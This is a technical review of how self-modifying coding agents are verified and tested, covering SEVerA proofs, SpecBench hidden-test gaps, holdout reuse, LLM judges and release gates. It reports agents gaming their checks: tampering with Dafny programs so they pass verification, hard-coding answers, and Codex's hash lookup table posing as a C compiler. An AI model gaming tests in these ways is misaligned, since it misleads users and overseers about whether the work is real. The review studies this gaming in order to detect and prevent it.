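One candidate program obtains two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, and returns a·x + b. The verifier has no information about a and b except these limits, and tuning could settle on a bad pair, so the program has to be correct for every possible pair. With a = b = 0, it returns 0 at x = 1, where the specification requires at least 1. The verifier therefore rejects the program, even though other pairs work, such as a = b = 1, which gives x + 1 and satisfies both bounds.

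Another candidate returns 0 when x is 0 and otherwise returns a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. This one has a proof:

1. If x = 0, the program returns 0, and 0^0.8 is also 0.
2. If 0 < x ≤ 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power. Since d ≤ 0.8, x^d ≥ x^0.8. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, can't make the result smaller.
3. If x ≥ 1, a larger exponent gives a larger power. Since d ≥ 0.5, x^d ≥ x^0.5 = √x, and again a is at least 1.

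The proof holds for every permitted a and d. The verifier can't evaluate powers, so the user supplies the two facts about exponents as axioms.

Tuning then trains the two networks and produces a = 1.11 and d = 0.503. The true values are a = √1.23, or about 1.109, and d = 0.5. At x = 4, the tuned program returns about 2.229, while the true function gives 2.218.

Banerjee and colleagues use the rejected line to argue that specifications steer the search towards better programs, because no straight line fits a square root well. The example only partly supports this. If the planner had limited a and b to the range from 1 to 1.5, the line would have passed verification too, and its poor score would have been the only reason to reject it.

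### A program with a loop

The agent that annotates Dafny programs is a longer program, and its proof needs an invariant. The agent makes up to five attempts to annotate the input program p and returns the first version that verifies. If none does, it returns its latest attempt, which is held in the variable `best`.

The planner wrote a loop invariant requiring that, before every pass, `best` differ from p only in its annotations. This holds at the start because `best` is p. Every later value of `best` comes from a guarded call whose contract is this same condition, so the invariant holds after each pass, and whatever the agent returns satisfies the specification. To show that the loop ends, the program also includes the condition that the number of remaining attempts falls with each pass.

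This agent can comply and still fail at its job, since the constraint forbids tampering but doesn't require a successful proof.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let A stand for all the axioms and library contracts that the user supplied. The soundness theorem concerns any program f* that SEVerA returns:

A ⇒ for every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f*(x)).

Each guarded call meets its contract whatever the model's weights. The verifier proved that the specification follows from those contracts, so the specification also holds for all weights. Learning changes only the weights, and SEVerA returns either a program from the pool or nothing. The theorem does not cover how often it returns nothing.

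A separate theorem covers reward. Under the same three conditions, for any model with any weights and any prompt, there is a compliant program that scores at least as well on D. The theorem relies on the earlier result that wrapping a model in a guarded call never lowers its average reward. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge in their March 2026 version that SEVerA may not find such a program, because the planner might never propose one within the budget.

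That gap looks easy to close. The program in the proof is a single guarded call with the user's specification as its contract. A designer could add this program to the pool at the start. SEVerA returns the best agent in the pool, so the result could not score worse on D than this program.

The theorem requires every permitted output to score higher than every forbidden one. Banerjee and colleagues state that the Dafny task meets this condition, but it doesn't, because a tampered program and an honest program that fails to verify both score 0. The theorem's main conclusion still holds, since replacing an output that scores 0 can't lower the total, but the claim of a strict improvement does not.

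The condition fails in symbolic regression. At x = 1, where the true value is about 1.11, a nearly correct answer of 0.99 violates the bound even though a useless answer of 100 satisfies it. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about reward on that task, though the soundness theorem still applies.

### The experiments at a glance

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on symbolic regression and on five benchmarks in which an LLM performs the task. For each benchmark they gave SEVerA a small training set and measured the result on held-out cases. They compared it with a single call to the same model and with a strong existing system. On four of the five they also ran SEVerA without constraints. In that version the planner has the same library but not the specification, and SEVerA accepts any program that parses and has consistent types.

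The table gives success rates, with the share of cases that violated the specification in brackets. The paper does not list the number of test cases, so those counts are inferred from its data splits and percentages.

| Benchmark (test cases) | Single model call | Existing system | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (99) | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
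| DafnyBench (707) | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| τ²-bench retail (97) | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| τ²-bench airline (38) | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
| GSM-Symbolic (47) | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | not run | 66.0% (0%) |

SEVerA has the highest success rate in every row and no violations. The success rates are much stronger evidence in some rows than in others.

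### Annotating Dafny programs

On the two Dafny benchmarks, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SEVerA did no tuning. The existing system, published with DafnyBench, generates annotations, runs the verifier and feeds the errors back to the model. A program counts as a success if it verifies and the agent has not altered it.

The runs without constraints show that tampering can make agents look better than they are when the only test is whether programs verify. By that measure, unconstrained search beat the existing system on both benchmarks, by 88.9% to 87.9% on HumanEvalDafny and by 84.8% to 84.0% on DafnyBench. Once the altered programs no longer count, unconstrained search does worse than the existing system on both, with 84.8% against 86.9% on HumanEvalDafny and 79.2% against 81.6% on DafnyBench.

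With constraints, SEVerA solved about ten more programs than the existing system on HumanEvalDafny and about 53 more on DafnyBench. The DafnyBench result is the best supported in the paper, because the lead is 7.5 percentage points and its rough 95% margin of error is under four points if the two runs are independent samples. SEVerA used about a fifth more tokens per program, so a little of the gain may come from extra computation.

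The comparison omits an obvious competitor, Banerjee and colleagues' DafnyPro, which reached 95.3% on HumanEvalDafny and 86.2% on DafnyBench with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures aren't strictly comparable with SEVerA's, because the test programs differ and DafnyPro's developers had repaired 70 faulty programs in DafnyBench. Still, DafnyPro, a hand-built agent with eight expert-written proof hints, came within three points of SEVerA. Matching such a system with an automatic search is useful because it saves the expert's time, but it is weaker evidence that the search finds agents people could not have designed.

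### Customer service

On τ²-bench, the hard constraint applies to each tool call, while the score counts the conversations in which the agent resolved the request. All the agents in the table used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. SEVerA did not tune the model because a retail conversation uses about 460,000 tokens, and training on conversations that long would have been too expensive.

The existing system is Agent-C, which enforces the same policies with a fixed, handwritten agent. Both it and SEVerA eliminated violations, so the comparison depends on their success rates. The percentages fit about 52 successes against 41 in 97 retail conversations, and about 20 against 15 in 38 airline conversations. These counts are also inferred. The rough 95% margins of error on the leads are 14 percentage points for retail and 22 for airline, both larger than the leads. The paper reports no repeated runs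 that might narrow them. SEVerA also chose its airline agent by performance on only ten training conversations, so one lucky conversation could raise a candidate's score by ten points.

The advantage over SEVerA's unconstrained version is even smaller, at about four retail conversations and three airline ones. The constraints did clearly remove violations, which had affected a quarter of the unconstrained agent's airline conversations, and success did not visibly fall.

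Banerjee and colleagues also highlight that SEVerA with Qwen3-8B beat Agent-C with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks, by 52.6% to 47.3%, a lead of about two conversations. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Agent-C, makes the comparison look less impressive. On τ²-bench's predecessor, it reported that Agent-C with Claude scored 43.5% on airline tasks but 80.5% on retail, far above SEVerA's 53.6%.

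The airline tasks also do a poor job of distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. Kamath and colleagues found that Agent-C scored 39.3% on them with Qwen3-8B and 35.8% with a version of Qwen3 four times as large, although the larger model was well ahead on retail. A narrow win on the airline tasks is therefore little evidence that a specification can make up for a weaker model.

### What tuning added in the maths task

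SEVerA tuned an LLM on only one benchmark, GSM-Symbolic. It trained Qwen3-8B on 50 problems by adding a small set of trainable weights and keeping the original weights fixed.

For each prompt, the model writes eight answers. Training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer's score in training is

log(R·s + ε) + log(λ·c + ε).

R is the reward, s is 1 if this answer became the agent's final output and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the answer met its contract and 0 otherwise. The user chooses the weight λ, and ε is a small number that prevents the logarithm of zero. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, a correct final answer scores about 0.02, a well-formed wrong answer scores −4.6, and a malformed one scores −9.2. The model therefore learns to avoid malformed expressions as well as wrong ones, even though the guarded call would have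 caught the malformed ones.

To see which part of this score mattered, Banerjee and colleagues trained with each part alone:

| Training signal | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 47 (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 53.2% | 25 |
| Contract only | 55.3% | 26 |
| Reward only | 61.7% | 29 |
| Both | 66.0% | 31 |

Training on the contract alone helped the agent solve one more problem. This small gain is unsurprising, since the untuned agent's answers were already well formed. The paper concludes that the two signals complement each other, but its evidence is a difference of two problems between the last two rows of the table. No version violated the constraint, as the soundness theorem predicts.

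The headline comparison of 66.0% with 44.7% is not quite fair to the existing system, CRANE, which had no training on these problems. Training accounts for 12.8 points of the 21.3-point difference. The paper also doesn't include a model trained without constraints, so it is unclear whether the constraints helped or hindered learning.

A further theorem shows that if ε is small enough to ignore, the average reward on D is at least exp(J)/λ, where J is the best average training score reached so far. This bound is useful when every example earns partial credit. When answers are either right or wrong, a single wrong answer in the training set makes J so negative that the bound falls to about zero.

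The speed figures also deserve some caution, because SEVerA is slower than CRANE in the March version and faster in the October one. In March, Banerjee and colleagues reported that SEVerA took 18.8 seconds per problem before tuning and 16.7 after, against 12.4 for CRANE. The October version gives 12.8 and 11.7 seconds for SEVerA and 18.4 for CRANE, with the same accuracies.

### Fitting formulas

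The symbolic regression test had 35 tasks like the square-root example. Each had 600 noisy measurements for training and 400 for testing, at noise levels of 5% and 10%. At both levels, SEVerA found a verified program for the same 33 tasks and none for the other two.

The two competing methods don't enforce the bounds. PySR, which evolves formulas by mutation and selection, violated them on the test data in 63% of tasks. LLM-SR, in which an LLM writes programs with adjustable numbers, violated them in 31% of tasks at the lower noise level and 34% at the higher.

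SEVerA's formulas were also more accurate. Banerjee and colleagues compared its errors with each competitor's only on tasks where that competitor had respected the bounds. At 5% noise, SEVerA's average error was 0.059 against PySR's 0.311, and 0.020 against LLM-SR's 0.158. At 10% noise, the gap with PySR was smaller, at 0.088 against 0.122. PySR respected the bounds in only about 13 tasks, so one or two very bad fits could account for much of the difference.

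This is the task where a specification can help most, because the bounds contain information about the answer that the noisy data lack. A fairer test would therefore have included a method that was also given the bounds. The paper cites several earlier methods for fitting formulas under constraints but does not compare SEVerA with any of them.

### Where the gains come from

Banerjee and colleagues attribute SEVerA's higher scores mainly to pruning. They argue that a specification rules out programs that cheat, which forces the planner to look for better strategies. To support this, they exclude every case in which the fallback supplied the answer. SEVerA still leads the existing system by 8.1 points on HumanEvalDafny, down from 10.1, and by 9.7 points on the airline tasks, down from 13.2.

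So the fallback isn't the source of the gains. But unlike competing agents, SEVerA's agents also get up to five tries at each call and tell the model which part of the contract it broke. Without that feedback, SEVerA solved only about two more HumanEvalDafny programs than the existing system. Most of its lead on that benchmark seems to depend on help the agent receives while it runs, and pruning can explain only a small part.

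The programs support the same conclusion. The paper credits the specialised calls that the planner designs for each kind of failure. For the maths task, these include three calls that repair malformed expressions with successively simpler prompts. None of the three can run in the published program, for the same reason as the unused repair call in the Dafny annotator. That leaves a single guarded call with a good prompt. The customer service agent's call for recovering from policy violations can't run either. The planner may have written this unused code because it is instructed to check the specification before every return.

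This doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it suggests that a developer could get much of the benefit by writing one guarded call by hand, at least on tasks as simple as the maths one.

### What the proof takes on trust

The soundness theorem depends on A, the user's axioms and library contracts, so a small error in A can let the verifier prove false claims. Suppose the user writes an axiom that a larger exponent never gives a smaller power, but forgets the condition x ≥ 1 and asserts it for every x ≥ 0. Together with the correct axiom for x ≤ 1, this implies that 0.5^0 = 0.5^0.5. The library contracts give 0.5^0 = 1 and (0.5^0.5)^2 = 0.5, so the verifier can derive 1 = 0.5. From this contradiction it can prove anything, including that the rejected straight line meets its bounds.

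A contract can also hold for real numbers but fail in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Under the library's contract, the square root of x multiplied by itself is exactly x, but in Python the square root of 2 multiplied by itself is 2.0000000000000004. An error this small rarely matters, but it could violate a bound that the program would otherwise meet exactly.

The zero violation rates give some support to the assumption that the translation into Python is faithful, because a badly wrong translation would probably have produced a violation somewhere in nearly a thousand test cases. They provide little evidence that the checkers are correct, which SEVerA also assumes. If the tampering check missed some kind of change, it would miss it in both the guarded call and the evaluation, and the violation rate would still be zero.

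The proof doesn't cover resource use. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications set no limits on model calls, tokens or time, and suggest adding such limits as further hard constraints.

### Agents that edit themselves

SEVerA rewrites the agents it produces, but not itself. People wrote its search loop, its prompt template for the planner and its rule for choosing the best agent, and these stay the same throughout. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the program that proposes the edits edits its own code.

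SEVerA's method could in principle apply to a self-editing agent, with a new proof for each version, but two of its requirements would be hard to meet. The agent's harness would have to be written in the small part of Dafny that SEVerA can verify, but most existing harnesses are in languages such as Python. The library functions must also be pure, meaning they always give the same output for the same input and change nothing else, which rules out shell commands that edit files.

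The customer service agent's design suggests a way around the second problem. Its program reads the conversation and the record of earlier tool calls, then returns a list of proposed calls that comply with policy given that record. Other software executes the calls, so the program never changes a booking itself. If that software executes exactly the calls on the list and records them accurately, every call in the conversation complies, because each was checked against an accurate record. A coding agent could return its file edits and shell commands in the same way, but its proof would then depend on the software that executes them, which would have to be part of the trusted layer.

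## Testing on cases the agent has not seen

Most coding agents can't have a proof like SEVerA's, and nobody has a complete formal specification of what users want from, say, a database engine. Developers rely on tests instead. As the faulty `largest` function showed, passing visible tests is weak evidence that code works on other inputs, so developers need held-out tests too. These can also measure soft objectives, such as whether a patch fixes the reported bug.

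### Building a held-out suite

A hidden test can't add requirements, because any program that does what the task states must be able to pass it. If the task doesn't mention how to order tied results, no test should require a particular order. Visible tests need the same care. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 programming problems, nine of which had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's coding agent Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine, but on only one of the other 145.

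Hidden tests should use the required features in new combinations. If one visible test checks that a program can sort a table and another checks that it can filter one, a hidden test can require both at once. An agent that has only learned to satisfy each visible test will often fail it.

The developers also need a reference solution that passes both suites, which shows that the tests don't contradict one another. They can use the same solution to make new tests. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes how the benchmark LiveCodeBench pairs a reference solution with a program that generates inputs. Running the solution on a new input gives the expected answer, so developers can make as many tests as they like. However, a bug in the reference solution can make the expected answers wrong.

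Finally, the agent must have no access to the hidden tests, which therefore belong in the trusted layer.

### SpecBench

The largest study of this design for coding agents is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026). In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a whole program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. A hidden suite, with 93 tests on average, checks those features in combination.

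In the task to build an SQL database, for example, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might join employees to departments, group the result by department and keep only the large groups, all in one query. The measure of interest is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

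Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they ran with several other models. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely.

The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. It grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the abstract, and by 27 according to the body of the paper. The 27-point figure is for the 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so a typical run's gap may grow at a different rate. Code size alone is also a poor predictor of the gap (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

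Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Since weak and strong models did almost equally well on the visible tests, a developer who looked only at those tests could switch to a cheaper model and not notice that the programs had got worse.

Each agent worked inside a search loop that repeatedly prompted it for a better version. AIDE branches from the version with the highest visible score. Linear refines a single version and returns the last one, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best version so far. No loop was reliably better than the others. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 points with all three, Codex did best on hidden tests with AIDE, and OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

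Longer searches didn't remove the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse. An earlier study by the same team, included in the paper's appendix, found a stronger effect when agents tried to speed up small GPU programs. The share of tasks that improved on the public measure exceeded the share that improved on the private one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. However, the private measure was the speed of an entire training run. If a GPU program takes up 1% of that run, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5%, which measurement noise could easily hide. Some of those "hacks" may have been real improvements that were too small to matter.

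Zhao and colleagues tested whether showing the agent more tests would close the gap. When they added combination tests to the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, rose by 25 points on a C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. Their explanation is that extra tests help when the agent could have built the right thing but had no signal to do so, and can worsen results when the combinations are very hard to get right. The SQL result rests on only 11 hidden tests, according to the task list, so each is worth nine points. The hidden score is a safer guide than the gap in this experiment, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score and so shrink the gap without improving the program.

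### A compiler that didn't compile

The most striking failure came from Codex on the C compiler task. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler, and recorded what each one printed. It then wrote a 2,900-line table linking a hash of each program's text to that output. The resulting "compiler" hashes its input, looks up the recorded output and produces code that prints it.

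Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines. AIDE chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

The SQL database in the last row involved no such trick. The agent wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece passed its own tests. But the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table, so queries that used both grouping and joins failed.

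The hidden score is a better basis for choosing a program than the gap, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. A large gap is still a reason to read the code.

### Gaming or ordinary failure?

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap" and argue that a positive value reflects gaming. But an agent can also honestly try to build a database and fail, and their own results mostly support this objection. When they inspected the programs, deliberate exploits were rare, and features that didn't work together were much more common. They say the SQL failure emerged without any deliberate attempt to cheat.

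Their study of a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision supports the same conclusion. Nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench, yet it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 percentage points. It handled valid programs well, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid ones, such as a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.

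Of the 299 hidden compiler tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected anything would pass the other 238, or about 80%. If it also passed all the visible tests, its hidden score would be about 20 points lower than its visible score without any gaming. The tests are fair because rejecting invalid code is part of compiling C, but they check a separate requirement rather than a new combination of features.

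A second hidden suite would help to separate the causes. It would contain new tests of single features, written in the same way as the visible ones. The gap then splits into two parts:

gap = (visible − new single-feature) + (new single-feature − combinations).

The first part is large when a program depends on the particular visible tests, and the second is large when its features don't work together. The lookup table would fail both hidden suites, while the SQL database would probably pass the first and fail the second. SpecBench doesn't include this extra suite.

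Both programs are unfit for use, but the distinction matters for what the developers do next. If the agent memorised answers, they should stop selecting on the visible score. If it failed to combine features, they can try adding visible combination tests, which seemed to help with the SQL database.

### What a clean run is worth

Suppose a program passes every hidden test. How often might it still fail? Let p be its failure rate on the cases it will meet in use, and suppose that the n tests are independent random draws from those cases. The chance of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

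(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean tests | Failure rate they still allow |
|---|---|
| 11 (SpecBench's SQL task) | 24% |
| 93 (SpecBench's average) | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

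(For very small n, 3/n is slightly too high, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

Showing that an agent fails at most 1% of the time may be enough for a soft objective such as fixing bugs, but it is weak evidence that a rule holds on every input. An agent that handled 10,000 requests a day could still break the rule 100 times a day. Some programs can be tested on enough inputs to give a much tighter bound. Jain describes a system that translated Zopfli, a compression library, from C to Rust and checked the translation against the original on a million inputs. If the outputs all matched and the inputs were random draws from real use, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three in a million.

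Those conditions are often not met. Suppose 300 tests come from 30 templates with ten variations each, and a program that fails one variation fails all ten. The developers then have only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 10%. Running the same test ten times also adds no new cases, and only measures how much the model's behaviour varies on that one. If the mix of tests differs from what users send, the bound applies only to the tested mix.

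Independence also fails when developers choose a program because it passed. A program with a failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 tests. If an agent proposes 100 such programs, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes every test is over 99%. The developers might then conclude that they had found an unusually reliable program.

### How repeated use wears out a test set

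The problem gets worse when each new candidate depends on how earlier ones scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with pure noise. The experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the label more than half the time. An imaginary analyst looked for attributes that were slightly correlated with the label in the training data, and kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out data. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both sets. The analyst used the held-out data only to check attributes found in the training data, but even this made the held-out score unreliable.

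When a self-improving LLM system keeps changes because they scored better on the same tests, its score can overstate how well it does on new cases. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for about 20 rounds and keep the rewrites that scored best. When the same 16 questions were reused in each round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The tasks were text classification and school maths, so the figures may not carry over to code.

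Reusing a large test set inflates scores much more slowly. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) let a model improve a machine-learning program for 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round. When they simply kept the best candidate each round, a reused set of 2,000 examples overstated the final improvement by about 0.4 points, and one of 10,000 by less than 0.2. However, coding tests usually take far more resources to write and run than these examples, and few projects have 2,000 of them.

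There is also evidence that the worst-case theory is too pessimistic. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, point out that machine-learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. They suggest that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe briefly. To test this, they asked a fresh agent to reproduce a result from a very short prompt and the training data. Results they had deliberately overfitted did not reproduce. The same check would probably catch a lookup table, because a short prompt has no room for stored answers.

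### Making a test set last longer

Hidden tests stay useful for longer when the agent learns less from each use. Dwork and colleagues give an argument for this. Suppose the agent's random choices are fixed in advance. After it has received k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so there are at most 2ᵏ programs it could propose next. The chance that a bad one passes is therefore at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single bad program chosen in advance.

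Suppose the agent has received ten such answers and the developers want 95% confidence that the next program fails at most 1% of the time. They need

2¹⁰ × 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 990 clean tests instead of 300. If the agent had learned the exact number of tests passed each time, there would be n + 1 possible answers per round in place of two, and the same calculation would require about 9,400. These are worst-case figures, but they show how much a detailed score can cost.

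Dwork and colleagues also designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst asks for the average score of some program or classifier.
2. Thresholdout compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data.
3. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
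4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result on the random data. It can answer a huge number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. For a suite like SpecBench's, where the visible and hidden scores often differ by design, the budget for such questions could run out quickly.

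*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, under which the organisers publish a new score only if it beats the previous best by some margin. If the margin is one percentage point and the best score is 80%, a competitor whose submission scores 80.6% is shown 80%, and one whose submission scores 82.1% is shown 82%. Competitors therefore can't use small, lucky gains to guide their next submissions.

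Developers can also replace tests. This takes little work if they have an input generator and a reference solution, but new inputs from the same generator won't cover kinds of cases it never produces. When a hidden test exposes a bug and the developers show it to the agent, that test is no longer hidden and needs to be replaced.

Whatever they do during the search, developers should keep some tests out of it. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest versions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias from the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. Using such results to approve a series of changes is a separate statistical problem.

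### Reading the code as well

Hidden tests check only a program's behaviour. A person or another language model reading the code can notice a table of stored answers even if the program passes. Gabor and colleagues compared the two approaches on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They hid up to ten random tests per problem and let the agents edit any file in their working directory, including the visible tests. An LLM judge then read each problem and the submitted program, and classified the program as gaming, as a heuristic that works only in some cases, or as a legitimate attempt.

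The hidden tests flagged some honest programs and missed some heuristics. Fourteen programs from three agents passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven gamed the tests, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every test. Some programs contained hard-coded answers but still failed the visible tests, so comparing pass rates would have missed them.

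The best judges did better. On problems with fair tests, GPT-5's only known error was one false alarm, and GPT-4.1 had none. Gabor and colleagues concluded that the hidden tests added little to what the judge had already found.

That conclusion rests on only 12 cases of gaming. People reviewed the programs that at least one method flagged and spot-checked some of the rest, so a case that every method missed could have gone unnoticed. The hidden tests were also a random sample of the same kind as the visible ones, whereas SpecBench's hidden tests combine features. The programs were short, which makes it easier for a judge to spot something odd.

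No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, but related studies suggest that judges are less reliable in other settings. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four judges on 1,577 coding examples. The best caught 87% of the gaming and raised false alarms on 4.7% of the honest examples, while two others missed about a third of the gaming. If gaming were rare, even the best judge would produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 of 10,000 programs were gaming, it would flag 87 of them and about 465 honest programs.

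Judges can overfit too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small sample, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed only 51.9% of the time. The same paper describes an optimiser that raised its score by packing the judge's favoured keywords into every answer. An agent that learns a judge's verdicts can overfit to them, as it can to a set of tests, and the judge then becomes less useful for evaluating that agent.

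It makes sense to use both hidden tests and judges because they catch different problems. The hidden tests exposed problems in the SQL database, which a judge looking for cheating would probably have passed because its code was an honest attempt. Judges can also catch cheating that hidden tests miss. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two LLM judges to audit 453 GPU programs that had passed hidden tests and still appeared faster than the standard version, and the audit confirmed six remaining hacks. Hidden tests make a good first filter because they are usually cheaper to run and can't be swayed by text inside a program. Judges can then read the programs that pass, and people can check the ones the judges flag.

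## Deciding whether to adopt a proposed change

When a self-modifying agent produces a new version of itself, a gate decides whether that version, the candidate, replaces the incumbent, the version now in use. The gate has to answer two questions:

- Does the candidate still meet every hard constraint?
- Is it better than the incumbent?

An agent should adopt a candidate version of itself only if the candidate passes both a constraint check and a performance comparison with the current version. A candidate that fixes more bugs but can edit test files fails the constraint check, and one that obeys every rule but fixes fewer bugs fails the comparison. It makes sense to check the constraints first, because the comparison uses up fresh test cases, which would be wasted on a candidate that breaks a rule.

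### Rechecking what changed

A proof about the current version of an agent doesn't cover new code, so the verifier has to prove the changed parts again. Contracts can limit how much it has to prove. Suppose an agent has a function called `choose_file`, whose contract guarantees that it returns a file the agent may edit, and 40 other functions call it. The verifier proved those 40 using only the contract, not the code inside `choose_file`. If a proposed change rewrites that code but keeps the contract, the verifier only has to prove that the new code meets the contract. It also has to recheck all 40 callers if the change weakens the contract.

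The same reasoning applies to SEVerA's guarded calls:

| What the candidate changes | What the verifier must prove again |
|---|---|
| The model or its weights | Nothing |
| The prompt | That the code that builds it still terminates |
| The fallback | That the fallback meets the contract |
| The code around the call | That this code meets its own contract |
| The call's contract | That the fallback meets it, and that every function using the call is still correct |

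A change to the specification or the axioms would require re-examining every proof, but the agent can't edit either because both belong to the trusted layer.

Rechecking just the edited function is safe only if contracts cover every way one function can affect another. In an ordinary Python harness, a function can change a shared variable that another function reads, and rechecking only the edited function would miss the damage. Without such contracts, it is safer to rerun every check after every change.

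### Rerunning every check at each release

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes release gates for Antahkarana, an open runtime for agents. Each new feature has pass-or-fail checks, written before the feature itself. Every later change must pass all the checks written so far, so a new feature can't break an old guarantee unnoticed. A few invariants never change. The most important is that no action takes effect unless a control component has approved that specific action and issued a single-use token for it.

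Soni proved this invariant on a simplified model of the runtime, with steps such as approving an action, issuing a token and pausing an agent. At the size Soni chose, the model has 291 reachable states. A checker visited all of them and found that the token rule always held, along with two related rules: a paused agent takes no further action, and no token works twice. To show that the checker can detect errors, Soni also gave it three deliberately broken models, and it found a violation in each within eight steps.

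The evidence about the actual code comes from tests. Soni's system replays recorded runs of the code through the model, and the build fails if the code took a step that the model doesn't permit. A million runs passed this check, and a handmade run that bypassed approval failed it. The million runs were synthetic and legal by design, so they show only that the model accepts proper behaviour. A bug that no recorded run triggers could still let an action through without a token, even though the proof about the model is valid.

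Over six further releases, the collection grew from 122 tests to 563, and Soni reports that the original invariants held in every release without modification. Soni acknowledges that these repeated checks don't prove the next release will pass. The results are also self-graded.

The runtime can adopt a stricter safety policy by itself once the tests pass, but a person has to approve a looser one. Fixed code determines whether a change is stricter or looser, so the agent can't get a looser rule through by describing it as stricter. In one demonstration, the system proposed lowering the risk score at which it notifies someone from 0.80 to 0.59, and the runtime adopted this stricter threshold automatically.

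One of the later releases added a gate for changes meant to improve the agent's performance. Soni checked a model of this gate on all 72 possible inputs and confirmed, among other things, that it adopts a candidate only if its score on verified answers has strictly risen. In a run on real hardware, the accuracy of a small language model rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. A rise of 50 points is unlikely to be luck, but the gate accepts any rise, and the paper describes no test for whether a small one is due to chance.

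### Why a higher score isn't enough

Coding agents that are effectively identical can get very different scores by chance. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) tested one component of a self-improving agent on 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The component made no changes, so the agent was effectively the same as the control, yet the agent solved 36 problems and the control solved 29. A gate that adopts any higher-scoring candidate would have counted this difference as an improvement of 13 percentage points.

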